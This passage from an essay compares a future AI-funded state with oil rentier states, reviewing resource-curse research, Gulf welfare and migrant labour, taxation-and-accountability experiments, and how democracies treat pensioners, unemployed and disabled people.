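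Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with more than $500 of oil per person as producers, the difference was fivefold.

Their regression estimates are less dramatic and depend on the year they chose for the change. Assuming oil began to matter in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. Assuming it began in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because they average the effect on dictatorships with the effect on democracies, which other studies put at about zero. Even so, oil explained only about 3% of the variation in producers'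 scores after 1984.

Andersen and Ross's explanation for the timing matters for the comparison with AI. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies captured most of the rents from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. According to one study they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. On this account, oil did little to keep dictators in power while private companies took much of the profit, but it helped them a great deal once the state controlled the money. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove this. Oil prices also soared in the 1970s, so governments would have had far more to spend even if their share had stayed the same.

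Poor data on government revenue weakened many of these studies. Older datasets often mixed oil companies' tax payments with ordinary taxes, which could make a government funded by oil look like one funded by its citizens. *Taxation, Non-tax Revenue and Democracy* (Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal, 2018) used a new dataset that separates the two more reliably, and found robust evidence that governments with more non-tax revenue were less democratic. The same accounting problem could arise with AI, because its profits would probably reach governments as company tax. The 2018 comparison can't show whether paying tax itself makes people demand more from their government. Other researchers have tested that with experiments within single countries.

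An average across countries can also hide large differences between them. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, therefore studied 12 countries one at a time. They used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened to a country without oil by combining data from other countries. An earlier version of the study, Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil Discoveries and Democracy*, explains how this works:

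1. They found the year in which a country's oil discoveries peaked, which depends more on geology than on politics.
2. They built a weighted mix of countries without giant discoveries that had matched the country's earlier level of democracy, income and schooling.
3. They treated any gap that opened up after the peak as the effect of the oil.
4. They repeated the exercise on the comparison countries, as if those had found oil too, to see how often a gap that large appeared by chance.

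In most of the 12 countries, the discoveries reduced democracy in the long run, but they did not do so in countries that were already highly democratic. This is a small sample, but Masi and Ricciuti report that Kevin Tsui reached a similar result in 2011 by a different method. He found that larger discoveries slowed transitions to democracy in dictatorships and had almost no effect in countries that were already democratic.

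In the broadest recent synthesis, Smith and Waldner are more sceptical, arguing that any political resource curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin American producers have become democratic, while African and South-East Asian producers have diverged. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies at the end of the last century despite their oil. In some regions, oil may even have helped new democracies to last.

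Smith and Waldner also think that the small Gulf states distort the statistics through survivorship bias. Without oil, for example, Qatar might have become part of a larger neighbour. The data include the tiny monarchies that survived because of oil but not the ones that disappeared without it, so oil seems to produce monarchies. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no evidence of a political resource curse. This is hard to reconcile with Tsui's finding that the effect was no larger among Arab producers.

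Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. That claim has better support than the claim that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. The oil evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about what an AI-run economy would do to people already living under dictators than to people in democracies.

### Health and schooling

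Oil states do not always leave their people poor, though writers on AI sometimes assume they do. Oman is one of the best counterexamples. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each has had the same autocrat for decades, and both earned just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

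The gap is enormous, but the comparison is imperfect. Eibl and Hertog give child mortality for one country and infant mortality for the other. That probably doesn't exaggerate the difference, because infant deaths are only part of all child deaths. A bigger problem is that Oman began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's boom started in the mid-1990s, so Oman had nearly three more decades to build clinics.

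Oman's history is better evidence, because the same country had oil under two different rulers. Sultan Said kept the first oil money from his people. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools would produce rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

The Sultan still faced a rebellion, which began in Dhofar, in southern Oman, in 1965. By 1968 its leaders were openly Marxist and wanted to take over the whole country. Their main complaint was that Oman remained poor while it earned oil money and its neighbours grew richer. In 1970 a second movement attacked targets in the north, and that July the Sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support.

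Qaboos and the British agreed that development was necessary to prevent revolution. Oman went from 750 pupils in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and from 3 schools to 68 by 1973. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 but was still only 92% of revenue, so Qaboos could build schools and expand the army at the same time. By 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

To find out whether other rulers behaved the same way, Eibl and Hertog applied a version of the synthetic control method to countries around the world. They studied the 15 years after a mass movement began to seriously threaten the government. In oil-rich countries where the movement wanted to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment ended up about 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Access to good health care and basic education also became more equal. Oil-poor countries facing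 the same kind of threat showed no such gain, presumably because they could not afford to fight rebels and build schools at once. Separatist movements had no consistent effect either, perhaps because better schools rarely satisfy people who want their own state.

These estimates are based on only 7 to 16 threatened oil states, depending on the measure, and the result holds for threats from left-wing movements but not from religious or fascist ones. It also applies only to welfare. Physical repression rose after all types of threat, so rulers spent more on welfare while treating opponents more harshly.

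This research also explains why other studies often find that oil harms health and education. Many of them compare oil states with countries of the same income. Suppose oil raises a country's average income from $5,000 to $20,000 while its schools improve only a little. Its schools will look bad beside those of a country that reached $20,000 through industry, even though oil improved them. Eibl and Hertog point out that the few studies that avoid this mistake find that resources improve human development.

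The Omani case supports the formal models' emphasis on revolt. Qaboos did not need his people's taxes, but he spent money on them because he feared revolt. His father had the same kind of revenue and gave them very little. If AI made revolt hopeless, this reason for generosity would disappear. But Oman's services kept expanding for decades after the rebels lost. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last because taking them away would give the opposition a cause, which again assumes an opposition worth fearing. Within days of protests reaching Oman in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new government jobs.

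### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Qatar shows that being economically necessary is not enough to protect people. Citizens make up little more than a tenth of the population, and migrants make up more than nine tenths of the workforce. Yet citizens receive free schooling and health care, help with housing, and usually a well-paid government job, while migrants build the roads and clean the offices, often for a few hundred dollars a month.

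The migrants are weak partly because the kafala system ties a foreign worker's right to live in the country to an employer. For many years, workers in Qatar needed their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. Gulf economies need migrants in general but rarely need any particular one, because millions of people in South Asia and Africa would take the job. Governments can also deport workers who organise. When Bangladeshi cleaners went on strike in Kuwait in 2008, the government deported hundreds of them, although it also promised a minimum wage for cleaners.

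In 2020 Qatar stopped requiring migrant workers to get their employer's permission to change jobs, and the next year it introduced a minimum wage. Foreign journalists, trade unions and the International Labour Organization had been criticising its treatment of these workers for a decade, as it prepared to host the 2022 football World Cup. Qatar had needed builders just as much in the years before the reforms, but the migrants gained mainly when people with more influence took up their cause.

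Gulf rulers need their citizens' loyalty. They come from the citizen population and recruit many of their officials and police from it, so discontented citizens could threaten them in a way that deportable migrants can't. Citizens are also few, so keeping them comfortable costs little. The Gulf states show that generous welfare doesn't require productive work, but not that it would continue if rulers no longer needed citizens' loyalty.

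Citizens' political rights are much weaker than their benefits. Qataris elected most of their advisory council for the first time in 2021, but a 2024 referendum gave the ruler back the power to appoint all its members. Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the Gulf until the emir suspended it in May 2024. The government has since taken Kuwaiti nationality away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marriage. Most benefits depend on nationality, so people who lose it can also lose much of their livelihood.

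Benefits are also easy to cut when citizens have no rights. In 2020, after the oil price collapsed, the Saudi government tripled its sales tax to 15% and stopped a cost-of-living allowance for state employees. Citizens couldn't vote the government out in response. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) describes a survey in which Qatari citizens chose between subsidies and kinds of public spending. Their choices produced a clear ranking of what they most wanted to keep. A sensible ruler might pay attention to this ranking, but citizens can't make him follow it.

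### What Norway had before its oil

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969. By then, all men had been able to vote for about 70 years and all women for more than 50. The country also had honest officials, independent courts and a press that criticised the government. The state now takes 78% of oil companies' profits. It saves most of its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway uses the fund's returns to help pay for public services, whereas Alaska pays part of its oil money to residents as a dividend.

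Norway's experience fits Masi and Ricciuti's finding that oil did not harm countries that were already highly democratic. It also shows that a government can receive an enormous rent and still answer to its people, provided they already had the power to remove it when the money arrived. Goldstein and Salib use Norway to make the same point, and add that the state needed private companies' help to extract the oil.

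Norway has always needed its people, however. Most adults work and pay high taxes, and the oil fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of government spending in a typical year. So we can't tell whether Norway's institutions resisted the temptations of oil on their own or partly because the government still depended on taxpayers. Norway resembles a country where AI supplies much of the public revenue, rather than one where AI does nearly all the work.

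Older democracies can also become authoritarian. Venezuela had elected governments from 1958, and some scholars credit oil with keeping its democracy stable for decades. It still became authoritarian under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro, whose governments got much of their money from a state oil company. Venezuela's courts and civil service were much weaker than Norway's, so an early start with elections may not protect a democracy if these institutions are weak.

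### How closely AI would resemble oil

Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with rentier states fails. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the concept, but Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist who helped define it in 1987, applied it only to states that live mainly on rents from abroad. Goldstein and Salib quote him: "The existence of an internal rent, even substantial, is not sufficient." Beblawi also required that only a small part of the population be involved in producing the rent. In the standard case, a Gulf state owns the oil and sells it to foreigners, so it doesn't need to tax anyone.

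They are right about the definition, but it matters less once machines do the work. In 1987, domestic income came largely from people's work, so a government that relied on taxing it had to keep them productive. AI could break this link. If machines in a domestic data centre did work for a domestic factory that employed nobody, the income would be internal, yet the government could tax it without educating its people. Some AI income would meet even Beblawi's test, because a country with leading AI companies could earn a great deal from foreign customers.

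Their other objection is that a state taxing privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could threaten a shutdown. Venezuela shows how such a threat can fail. In December 2002, managers and workers at the state oil company shut down most of its production to force Chávez out. The economy shrank sharply, but after two months he was still in office, and he dismissed about 18,000 of the company's employees. He then had more control over the oil money than before. A government with loyal soldiers may be able to outlast the people who organise a shutdown. The threat was still serious, because replacing the staff was costly and output took a long time to recover.

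Drago and Laine argue that AI would be worse than oil because it could replace a ruler's officials and soldiers as well as his taxpayers. Gulf rulers have already used foreigners to reduce their dependence on their own people. Sultan Qaboos of Oman, for example, had military help from Iran from late 1972. Eibl and Hertog note that foreign backing may allow a regime to rely on repression without building support at home, but Qaboos had made his main decisions about welfare before the Iranians came. Automated forces, like foreign troops, would have few ties to the population, but they would stay in the country.

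They also point out that AI does not run out. A ruler who expects his oil to run dry, or the world to stop buying it, has a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them. While trying to do this, Saudi Arabia has given women more freedom to work and travel. A government with a permanent income from AI would have less reason to make such changes.

This part of the argument assumes that AI will keep producing large rents. Oil is profitable because it is scarce and some countries can extract it for far less than it sells for. If many companies sold almost equally good AI, competition would push prices down, and most of the benefit would go to their customers. The government would then lack a small group of hugely profitable companies to tax. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within years, so a state that needed new ones would depend on the companies that made them.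 Those companies are often abroad, and the state's dependence on them would give its own citizens little leverage.

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money to tell when the problem is beginning. Company taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They say oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But Norway and Congo get almost the same share of their revenue from these resources, and living conditions in the two countries are very different. The source of a government's revenue may show its incentives without showing much about how it will respond to them.

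Which view fits better depends heavily on who owns the AI. Goldstein and Salib distinguish four possibilities, and criticise Kulveit and colleagues for saying little about them. The comparisons with oil and the judgements in this table go beyond what Goldstein and Salib say.

| Who owns most of the AI | Who could cut off the government's revenue | Nearest parallel in oil | Which view fits better |
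|---|---|---|---|
| The government | The few people who run the systems | A Gulf monarchy, or Norway if elections still decide who governs | Drago and Laine's, unless elections hold |
| A few competing companies | Their owners and managers | The foreign oil companies before the 1970s | Drago and Laine's on ordinary people's economic leverage, Goldstein and Salib's on voters' power to tax |
| A large part of the public | Many citizens, if they control the systems and can act together | None | Goldstein and Salib's |
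| AI agents that own themselves | The agents | None | Neither, because people would have little economic leverage and the agents' aims are unknown |

Today's AI industry most resembles the case with a few competing companies. Andersen and Ross's account of the 1970s suggests that this could be safer than government ownership, because oil helped dictators most after the state took control of it. But those oil companies were foreign and had little interest in giving the public a voice. They could weaken a dictator's control of the money without helping his subjects. A later government could also nationalise AI, as many governments nationalised oil, and it would then have both the income and the machines.

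Nationalising AI would be harder for most countries than nationalising oil was. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that foreign companies had to deal with the governments of countries that had oil, while AI companies present their product as something any country can develop. A country that uses AI but hosts none of the leading companies might struggle to tax their profits, let alone nationalise the companies.

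Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that such a country could tax AI services where customers use them. This would raise money even if the data centre were abroad, and it would tie the government's revenue to spending at home. If ordinary people did much of that spending, the government would have a reason to keep them prosperous. But without wages, their spending would depend on money that the government or the owners of AI had already decided to give them.

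## Experiments on taxation and accountability

Researchers have tested whether paying tax itself makes people hold their government to account by studying smaller places where the source of public money changed and most other things stayed the same. In some studies, the researchers assigned the change at random. In others, known as natural experiments, oil prices or a government programme caused the change.

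These experiments bear on two claims. The first is that people watch and press a government harder when it spends their taxes than when it spends a windfall, which is money it gets without taxing them, such as oil royalties or foreign aid. The second is that a government funded by taxes serves people better. The second could be true even if the first is false, for example if officials are careless with windfalls whether or not anybody is watching.

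### A new tax in Kananga

In 2015 the Democratic Republic of Congo split its 11 provinces into 26, and the provincial government in Kananga, a city of about a million people, lost a territory rich in diamonds. Its finance minister said revenue fell by 40%. The government turned to a property tax that hardly anyone had ever paid, and agreed to introduce it in a random order so that the economist Jonathan Weigel could study the effects.

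*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) describes how collectors went door to door in 253 of the city's 431 neighbourhoods between April and December 2016. They wrote a tax number on each house and asked the owner to pay on the spot. Most owners owed about $2 a year, roughly what a typical household earned in a day. In the neighbourhoods the collectors visited, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere.

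The government had cancelled elections, so Weigel measured political activity in other ways. He gave 2,913 residents a form for evaluating the provincial government, which they had to take to a locked box in the city centre. He also invited 1,934 of them to public meetings with the finance minister, until violence in the city ended the meetings. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income, counting transport and lost time.

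In the untaxed neighbourhoods, 17% of those invited came to a meeting and about 10% of residents handed in a form. The tax campaign raised these figures by 4.5 and 2.4 percentage points. The share of people who did at least one rose from 16% to 21%. On average, eight months had passed since the collectors' visit, and the effect showed no sign of fading over the period studied.

The reason for this is less clear. People who paid were no more active than those who didn't, which suggests that paying didn't make people more active by giving them a sense that the money was theirs. Weigel thinks people were mainly bargaining. The government wanted tax from them, and they could refuse to pay until they got better roads or more honest spending. In about a third of the comments at the meetings, people explicitly offered to pay tax in exchange for better government. One person said, "Erosion threatens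 our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing," and asked why they should pay.

Weigel also points out that 86% of the participants from taxed neighbourhoods had paid nothing, but this is weak support for bargaining, because nearly nine in ten owners overall had paid nothing. People who had already paid could no longer bargain by withholding that year's tax, yet they took part about as often as the others. The campaign may also have convinced people that the government now had money worth arguing over. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods believed that it was collecting more. But people just across the street from a taxed neighbourhood must have seen the collectors too, and they were no more active than other untaxed residents. The case for bargaining therefore rests largely on what people said, but bargaining still fits the evidence better than the alternatives.

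Bargaining over tax is a form of leverage, but Weigel did not measure how the government responded, so the experiment can't show whether the bargaining achieved anything. Most residents were also being asked for a formal tax for the first time, and they may become less active as they get used to it, according to a summary from ICTD, a research centre on taxation.

The tax brought the government only about 5% of provincial revenue, but it made people more demanding whether or not they paid. Weigel suggests that this may be why many undemocratic governments prefer taxes hidden in the price of goods. A tax on the profits of AI companies would be even harder for most people to notice, and it wouldn't require collectors to visit their homes.

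### Taxes compared with windfalls

Everyone in Kananga lived under the same provincial government with the same budget, so the experiment tested the effect of asking people for tax, not the effect of funding a government by tax instead of oil. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, came closer to testing the effect of the funding source. During a public awareness campaign in Indonesia, she ran an experiment with 1,863 people, comparing some who went through a simulated tax with others for whom the public money was a windfall. Separately, she varied how much they learned about how the government spent its money.

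People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the budget. They were also more willing to punish their leaders, but only if they had been given little information about spending. Once people in the windfall group knew about misuse, they were no more tolerant of it than the taxpayers were. The tax did not make people participate more in politics or feel more influential. According to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, a team that reran Paler's data and code reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked.

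The result about information is encouraging for people who will never pay much tax. If an honest account of where the money went can anger people as much as a tax bill does, a free press and a good auditor could partly replace taxation in motivating people to hold their government to account. In the formal models, however, a ruler who doesn't depend on taxed work has more reason to restrict the press.

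Martin attributes the effect of tax to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it. In her laboratory games in Uganda, taxing people made them 12% more willing to punish a leader. The increase was 30% in the group with the most experience of paying taxes.

Larger studies have not found this difference. *Taxation without Representation?*, by de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, reports experiments on representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. People could sign petitions and donate money to have government spending scrutinised. About half did so, and people were no more likely to do it for tax money than for oil or aid money. A later version of the paper, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*, offers two possible reasons. Sales taxes are easy to overlook, and people in these countries may feel strongly that all public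 money is theirs.

These findings are compatible if a tax's effect depends on how vividly people experience it. Someone who has just handed over part of their earnings in a game, or found a collector at the door, knows they are being taxed, but many ordinary taxpayers don't. For *Public Resources and Accountability*, Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) read a list of common taxes to people in Peruvian mining districts. In the comparison group, 42% said they had paid none of them in the past year, even though the list included sales tax.

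### Ownership without payment

If people scrutinise public money because they feel it belongs to them, taxation may be only one way to create that feeling. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Owning It*, tested this in Kampala, the capital of Uganda, with 1,032 people who played the part of citizens in a game:

1. The citizen earns some money and the leader receives a fund of 10 units. In the tax version, the citizen earns 10 units and pays 5 in tax, which the researchers double to make the fund. In the windfall version, the citizen earns 5 units and the fund comes from outside, for example as oil money or aid.
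2. The citizen names the smallest payment from the fund that they would accept without punishing the leader.
3. The leader divides the fund between a salary for himself and a payment to the citizen.
4. If the payment is below the citizen's minimum, the citizen loses 1 unit and the leader loses 4.

Citizens met a different, anonymous leader in every round, so they gained nothing by punishing anyone. Their minimum therefore measures how bad the leader's behaviour had to be before citizens would pay to punish it. The average minimum was between 4.3 and 5.4 units, depending on the version of the game. Taxing citizens raised the minimum by 0.42 units.

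The researchers then repeated the windfall version, only this time they told citizens, before the leader received the oil money, that 5 units of it represented their share. The citizens never held this money, but their minimum rose by 0.44 units, about as much as if they had paid a tax. The same statement about aid money raised it by 0.40, but telling citizens that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans had no effect.

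The evidence that a sense of ownership caused these changes is weaker than the evidence for the changes themselves. For tax and aid, people's reported sense of ownership statistically accounted for about half the effect. For oil, the statement made people more willing to punish the leader but didn't clearly increase their reported sense of ownership, perhaps because the researchers used a cruder scale in that experiment.

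The effect is harder to find outside the laboratory. De la Cuesta and colleagues also surveyed 2,514 Ugandans, telling some of them how much oil or aid money the country had received over ten years and helping them work out how it could have benefited them. The researchers conclude that a stronger sense of ownership led people to put more pressure on leaders. Alvarado and colleagues describe the result more cautiously. In their account, the exercise made people feel more ownership but did not significantly change what they did across the full sample.

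Their own experiment in Peru was even less encouraging. It covered 1,950 people in four districts that received similar amounts from local taxes and from mining, so the researchers could give everyone in a district the same accurate budget figure while varying whether they said the money came from taxes or mining. People felt slightly more ownership of tax money than of mining money, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A short message stressing that the money came from people like them increased this feeling for taxes, but not significantly for mining revenue. The increase for taxes appeared only among people who knew they had paid at least two kinds of tax.

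The message did not make people more likely to sign a request for the mayor to explain the budget, or to give up a tenth of their survey payment to send him a postcard. Alvarado and colleagues report that it increased interest in monitoring the government by 0.17 standard deviations, but they looked only at people who said after hearing the message that they felt ownership. Such people tend to be more interested in monitoring anyway, so this comparison loses the main advantage of a randomised experiment.

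Peru's constitution already states that natural resources belong to the nation. Evidently, declaring common ownership in law does little by itself to make people feel like owners. This is consistent with the result in Kampala, where the general statement about oil also failed.

### How much reached residents

None of these experiments measured whether people got better services. The best evidence on that comes from local governments in Latin America.

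In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013), Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied Brazilian municipalities that receive royalties from oil, much of it offshore. Offshore oil can raise a local government's revenue without bringing much other business to the town, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the revenue. Municipalities with more oil reported spending more on public services. But household surveys and official records showed that services, infrastructure and incomes had improved much less than the reported spending would suggest, if at all.

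Lucie Gadenne's *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (2017) studied a Brazilian programme that helped municipalities collect their own taxes. Municipalities joined in different years, so she could compare those that had already joined with those that had not. The extra tax money paid for more and better school facilities. Extra grants from higher levels of government, which municipalities were equally free to spend, produced no measurable improvement in local infrastructure.

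Luis Martínez (2023) found a similar contrast in Colombia. He compared property tax, which brings in more after officials update old land valuations, with oil royalties, which rise and fall with the world price. Tax revenue did more to improve local services, while royalties led to more corruption. Alvarado and colleagues conclude from this group of studies that in parts of Latin America, windfalls cause corruption and patronage without improving public services, while taxes do improve them.

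This is stronger evidence than the experiments that the source of revenue affects people's lives, but it doesn't show that residents' scrutiny was the cause. A mayor may hesitate to hire teachers with royalties that could disappear next year. If unpredictability is the problem, a steady income from AI might fund services as well as taxes do. Gadenne's result counts somewhat against this explanation, since ordinary grants are usually steadier than oil royalties. Alternatively, a local government that becomes organised enough to collect taxes may also become better at running schools.

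The windfalls in these studies also mostly failed to help residents, rather than making them worse off. The towns kept their existing schools and clinics, but much of the new money didn't reach the public. If AI revenue followed the same pattern, people might gain little from an enormous increase in public wealth but keep the services they had.

But the governments in all these studies, like the rulers of oil states, still needed people as workers, officials and police. The experiments in Africa, Indonesia and Peru only changed how people thought about public money or asked them for a small tax, and most measured reactions within days or months.

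### What a public share in AI income might do

If people scrutinise their government because they feel that public money is theirs, they may do so even without paying tax. A public share in the income from AI could therefore have a similar effect to taxation. The results from Kampala suggest that people would resent a leader who took money they regarded as their share, even if they had never earned or held it.

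How the government presented the share would probably matter. A declaration that AI belongs to everyone would resemble the statement about oil that had no effect. Each person might instead need an amount in their own name and a regular report of what they were owed and had received. Leaders could also try to weaken people's sense of ownership. De la Cuesta and colleagues note that Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's oil reserves "my oil".

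The bigger difficulty is that people need a way to act on their resentment. In the Kampala game, a citizen could always take 4 units from a bad leader, because the researchers enforced the rule. In Kananga, people could withhold a tax the government wanted. People living on a share of AI income would have no payment to withhold, but they could use their votes where elections still decided who governed. Elsewhere, a strong sense of ownership could even be dangerous. De la Cuesta and colleagues expect that leaders may try to buy off the people who feel it most, and that authoritarian governments may repress them.

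## How people who do not work are treated and judged today

Rich democracies already support many millions of pensioners, long-term unemployed people and disabled people who earn little or nothing from work. These people can vote, but they can't gain leverage by threatening to stop working. Children are supported too, though they can't even vote. The treatment of these groups is the closest existing evidence of what an electorate does for people its economy doesn't currently need.

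### Four groups compared

Old-age benefits in the European Union came to €2,044 billion in 2024, or 41.5% of all social benefits, according to EUbusiness. Benefits for families with children were about a fifth of that, although the EU has nearly as many children as pensioners. The gap would be much narrower if school spending were counted, but adding health care, which pensioners use heavily, would widen it again.

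In the United States, the official poverty rate in 2024 was 9.9% for people aged 65 and over and 14.3% for children, according to UC Davis' *How is poverty status related to age?* (2025). It was 28.2% for adults without work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in 2024*. The table gives rough figures for the other comparisons.

| Group | Share of EU social benefits | Poverty in the United States | Voting in the United States |
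|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | 41.5% | 9.9% | About three quarters voted in 2024 |
| Children | About 8%, not counting schools | 14.3% | None |
| Disabled people | About 6% | Over a fifth of those of working age | About 6 points below other adults in 2020 |
| Unemployed people | About 4% | 28.2% of all adults without work, including carers and students | Lower than among people with jobs |

Neither retired nor unemployed Americans earn wages, but the retired are much less likely to be poor, mainly because Social Security, the public pension, lasts for life, while unemployment benefits in most states stop after 26 weeks. In Britain, the full state pension is about £1,045 a month in 2026–27, while a single unemployed person over 25 gets about £425. Both groups can also get help with rent.

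Pensioners don't do well everywhere, though. Across the OECD, 14.8% of people over 65 live on less than half the median income, compared with 11.5% of the whole population, according to the OECD's *Old-age income poverty*. The figures leave out the value of owning a home, so many pensioners look poorer than they are. Older people are less likely than others to be poor in France, the Netherlands and Norway, but in South Korea 40% are poor. Between 2011 and 2022, poverty rose by 1.8 percentage points among the old and fell by 1.6 points among children.

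In Estonia, old-age poverty rose by 30 points over those 11 years. The OECD notes that Estonian pensions rise more slowly than earnings, so retired people fall further behind as they age. The same could easily happen to people living on a public income in an economy that AI made much richer. They would fall further behind every year, even if no politician proposed a cut.

### Why pensioners usually do better than children

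According to the OECD, child poverty in Britain rose by 5.3 percentage points between 2011 and 2022, while old-age poverty rose by only 0.5. If governments helped people according to the expected financial return, children should have done better than pensioners. Spending on children is the most profitable investment because they will work and pay tax for decades, whereas most pensioners will never work again.

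Votes are the obvious explanation. In 2024 Britain's new Labour government took the winter fuel payment, worth up to £300 a year, away from about 10 million pensioners. Within a year it had restored the payment for most of them. By contrast, the two-child limit, which stopped poor families from claiming extra benefit for a third child, lasted from 2017 until April 2026. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, reported in *New data shows 4 million children in poverty* that 4 million British children, or 27%, were poor in 2024–25, on a broader measure of poverty than the OECD's.

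Benefits can also make the people who receive them more active in defending them. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell described how Social Security helped make older Americans unusually active in politics by giving them a secure income, free time and something to lose. Poorer pensioners, who depended on it most, were especially likely to contact politicians about it. This partly answers Kulveit and colleagues' worry that people living on a state income would have no leverage. Retired Americans have little economic leverage, but politicians are afraid to cut their pensions.

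However, voting can't fully explain pensions. In a 2004 paper, Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that democracies and dictatorships spent similar shares of national income on pensions, after allowing for income and the age of the population. The dictatorships used more torture, executions and censorship, so people without a vote could have welfare but not rights, as in Oman.

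Pensioners also have a moral claim based on what they paid in. In most countries today's workers pay for today's pensions, so a pensioner's own contributions have already been spent, but people still feel that somebody who paid for forty years has earned a pension. South Korea's experience suggests how much a record of contributions matters. Its national pension dates only from 1988, so many old people had little time to build up an entitlement, and democracy alone has not made up the shortfall.

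Finally, nearly everyone expects to grow old, so a worker of 40 who votes for good pensions is partly voting for their own. But no voter will be a child again, and most don't expect to spend years unemployed.

Automation would affect these explanations differently. People would still have votes, at least at first, and would still grow old. But someone born into an economy without work would never build up a record of contributions, so a pension system that pays people according to their careers would have no basis for paying them.

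### Disability rights

The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in December 2006, 67 years after Nazi Germany began killing disabled patients whom it considered unproductive. Most of the world's states have since ratified it. The convention includes rights to life, to make one's own legal decisions, to live in the community and to an adequate standard of living, none of which depends on being able to work.

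Disabled people campaigned for decades to win the rights they have now, often without any economic leverage. In 1977 about 150 protesters occupied a federal office in San Francisco for more than three weeks to demand long-delayed rules against disability discrimination in programmes that received federal money, and the government issued them. The protesters could disrupt an office and embarrass the president even if nobody needed their work.

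Politicians have promoted disability rights as a way to save money. When President George H. W. Bush signed the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990, he said the country was spending almost $200 billion a year to support disabled people, "in effect, to keep them dependent". The legal scholar Samuel Bagenstos argued in 2003 that the Act's supporters had presented it as a kind of welfare reform that would move disabled people off benefits and into jobs. The same motive survives in Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions page *The Timms Review* (2025) lists greater independence, "including through employment", as one aim of the department's review of disability benefits.

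The promise of higher employment among disabled people may have helped the Americans with Disabilities Act to pass, but the rise did not happen. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist found in 2001 that employment of disabled men of working age fell after the law came into force, perhaps because employers feared the cost of accommodating or dismissing them. Other economists dispute the cause. Congress still kept the Act, and in 2008 it widened the definition of disability to protect more people. The law's survival therefore did not depend on it delivering the promised economic return.

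Disability occurs in rich families as well as poor ones, so some powerful people have a personal reason to care about it. Senator Tom Harkin, the chief sponsor of the Americans with Disabilities Act, had a deaf brother and gave part of his speech on the bill in sign language.

Disabled people have generally won the right to enter buildings more easily than the right to an income. In 2016 the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities concluded that British welfare cuts had caused grave or systematic violations of disabled people's rights. The British government rejected the finding, and the committee had no power to enforce it.

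### Britain's attempt to cut disability benefits

In March 2025 the British government announced plans to cut two benefits. Personal independence payment (PIP) helps with the extra costs of a disability, whether or not the person works. The health element of universal credit gives more money to poor people whose condition prevents them from working. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) expected this to be the biggest welfare cut since 2015, according to IFA Magazine's *IFS responds to announced Govt. reforms to disability and incapacity benefits*.

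Waters (2025), in *Reforms to working-age benefits*, estimated that 800,000 people would lose an average of £4,500 a year in personal independence payment, a disability benefit, under a UK government plan. Another part of the plan would cut the health element of universal credit by an average of £1,100 a year for 3 million people. The government also planned to raise the basic rate of universal credit slightly, which would move some support from disabled people to unemployed people without an assessed disability.

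Labour had a majority of 165, so about 83 of its MPs could defeat the bill if every other party joined them. More than 130 signed an amendment that would have blocked it. The government responded by exempting people who already received PIP. This would have protected 370,000 claimants from losing around £4,150 a year each, according to the IFS, but it did not satisfy the rebels.

On 1 July, 90 minutes before the vote, the government dropped the PIP cuts altogether. The Independent's *Rattled Starmer scrapes through on welfare reform after last-minute concession* reported that the rest of the bill then passed by 335 votes to 260, with 49 Labour MPs against it. The original plan would have saved £5.5 billion a year by 2029–30. The version that passed would save essentially nothing, according to the IFS's *Changes to the Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment Bill* (2025).

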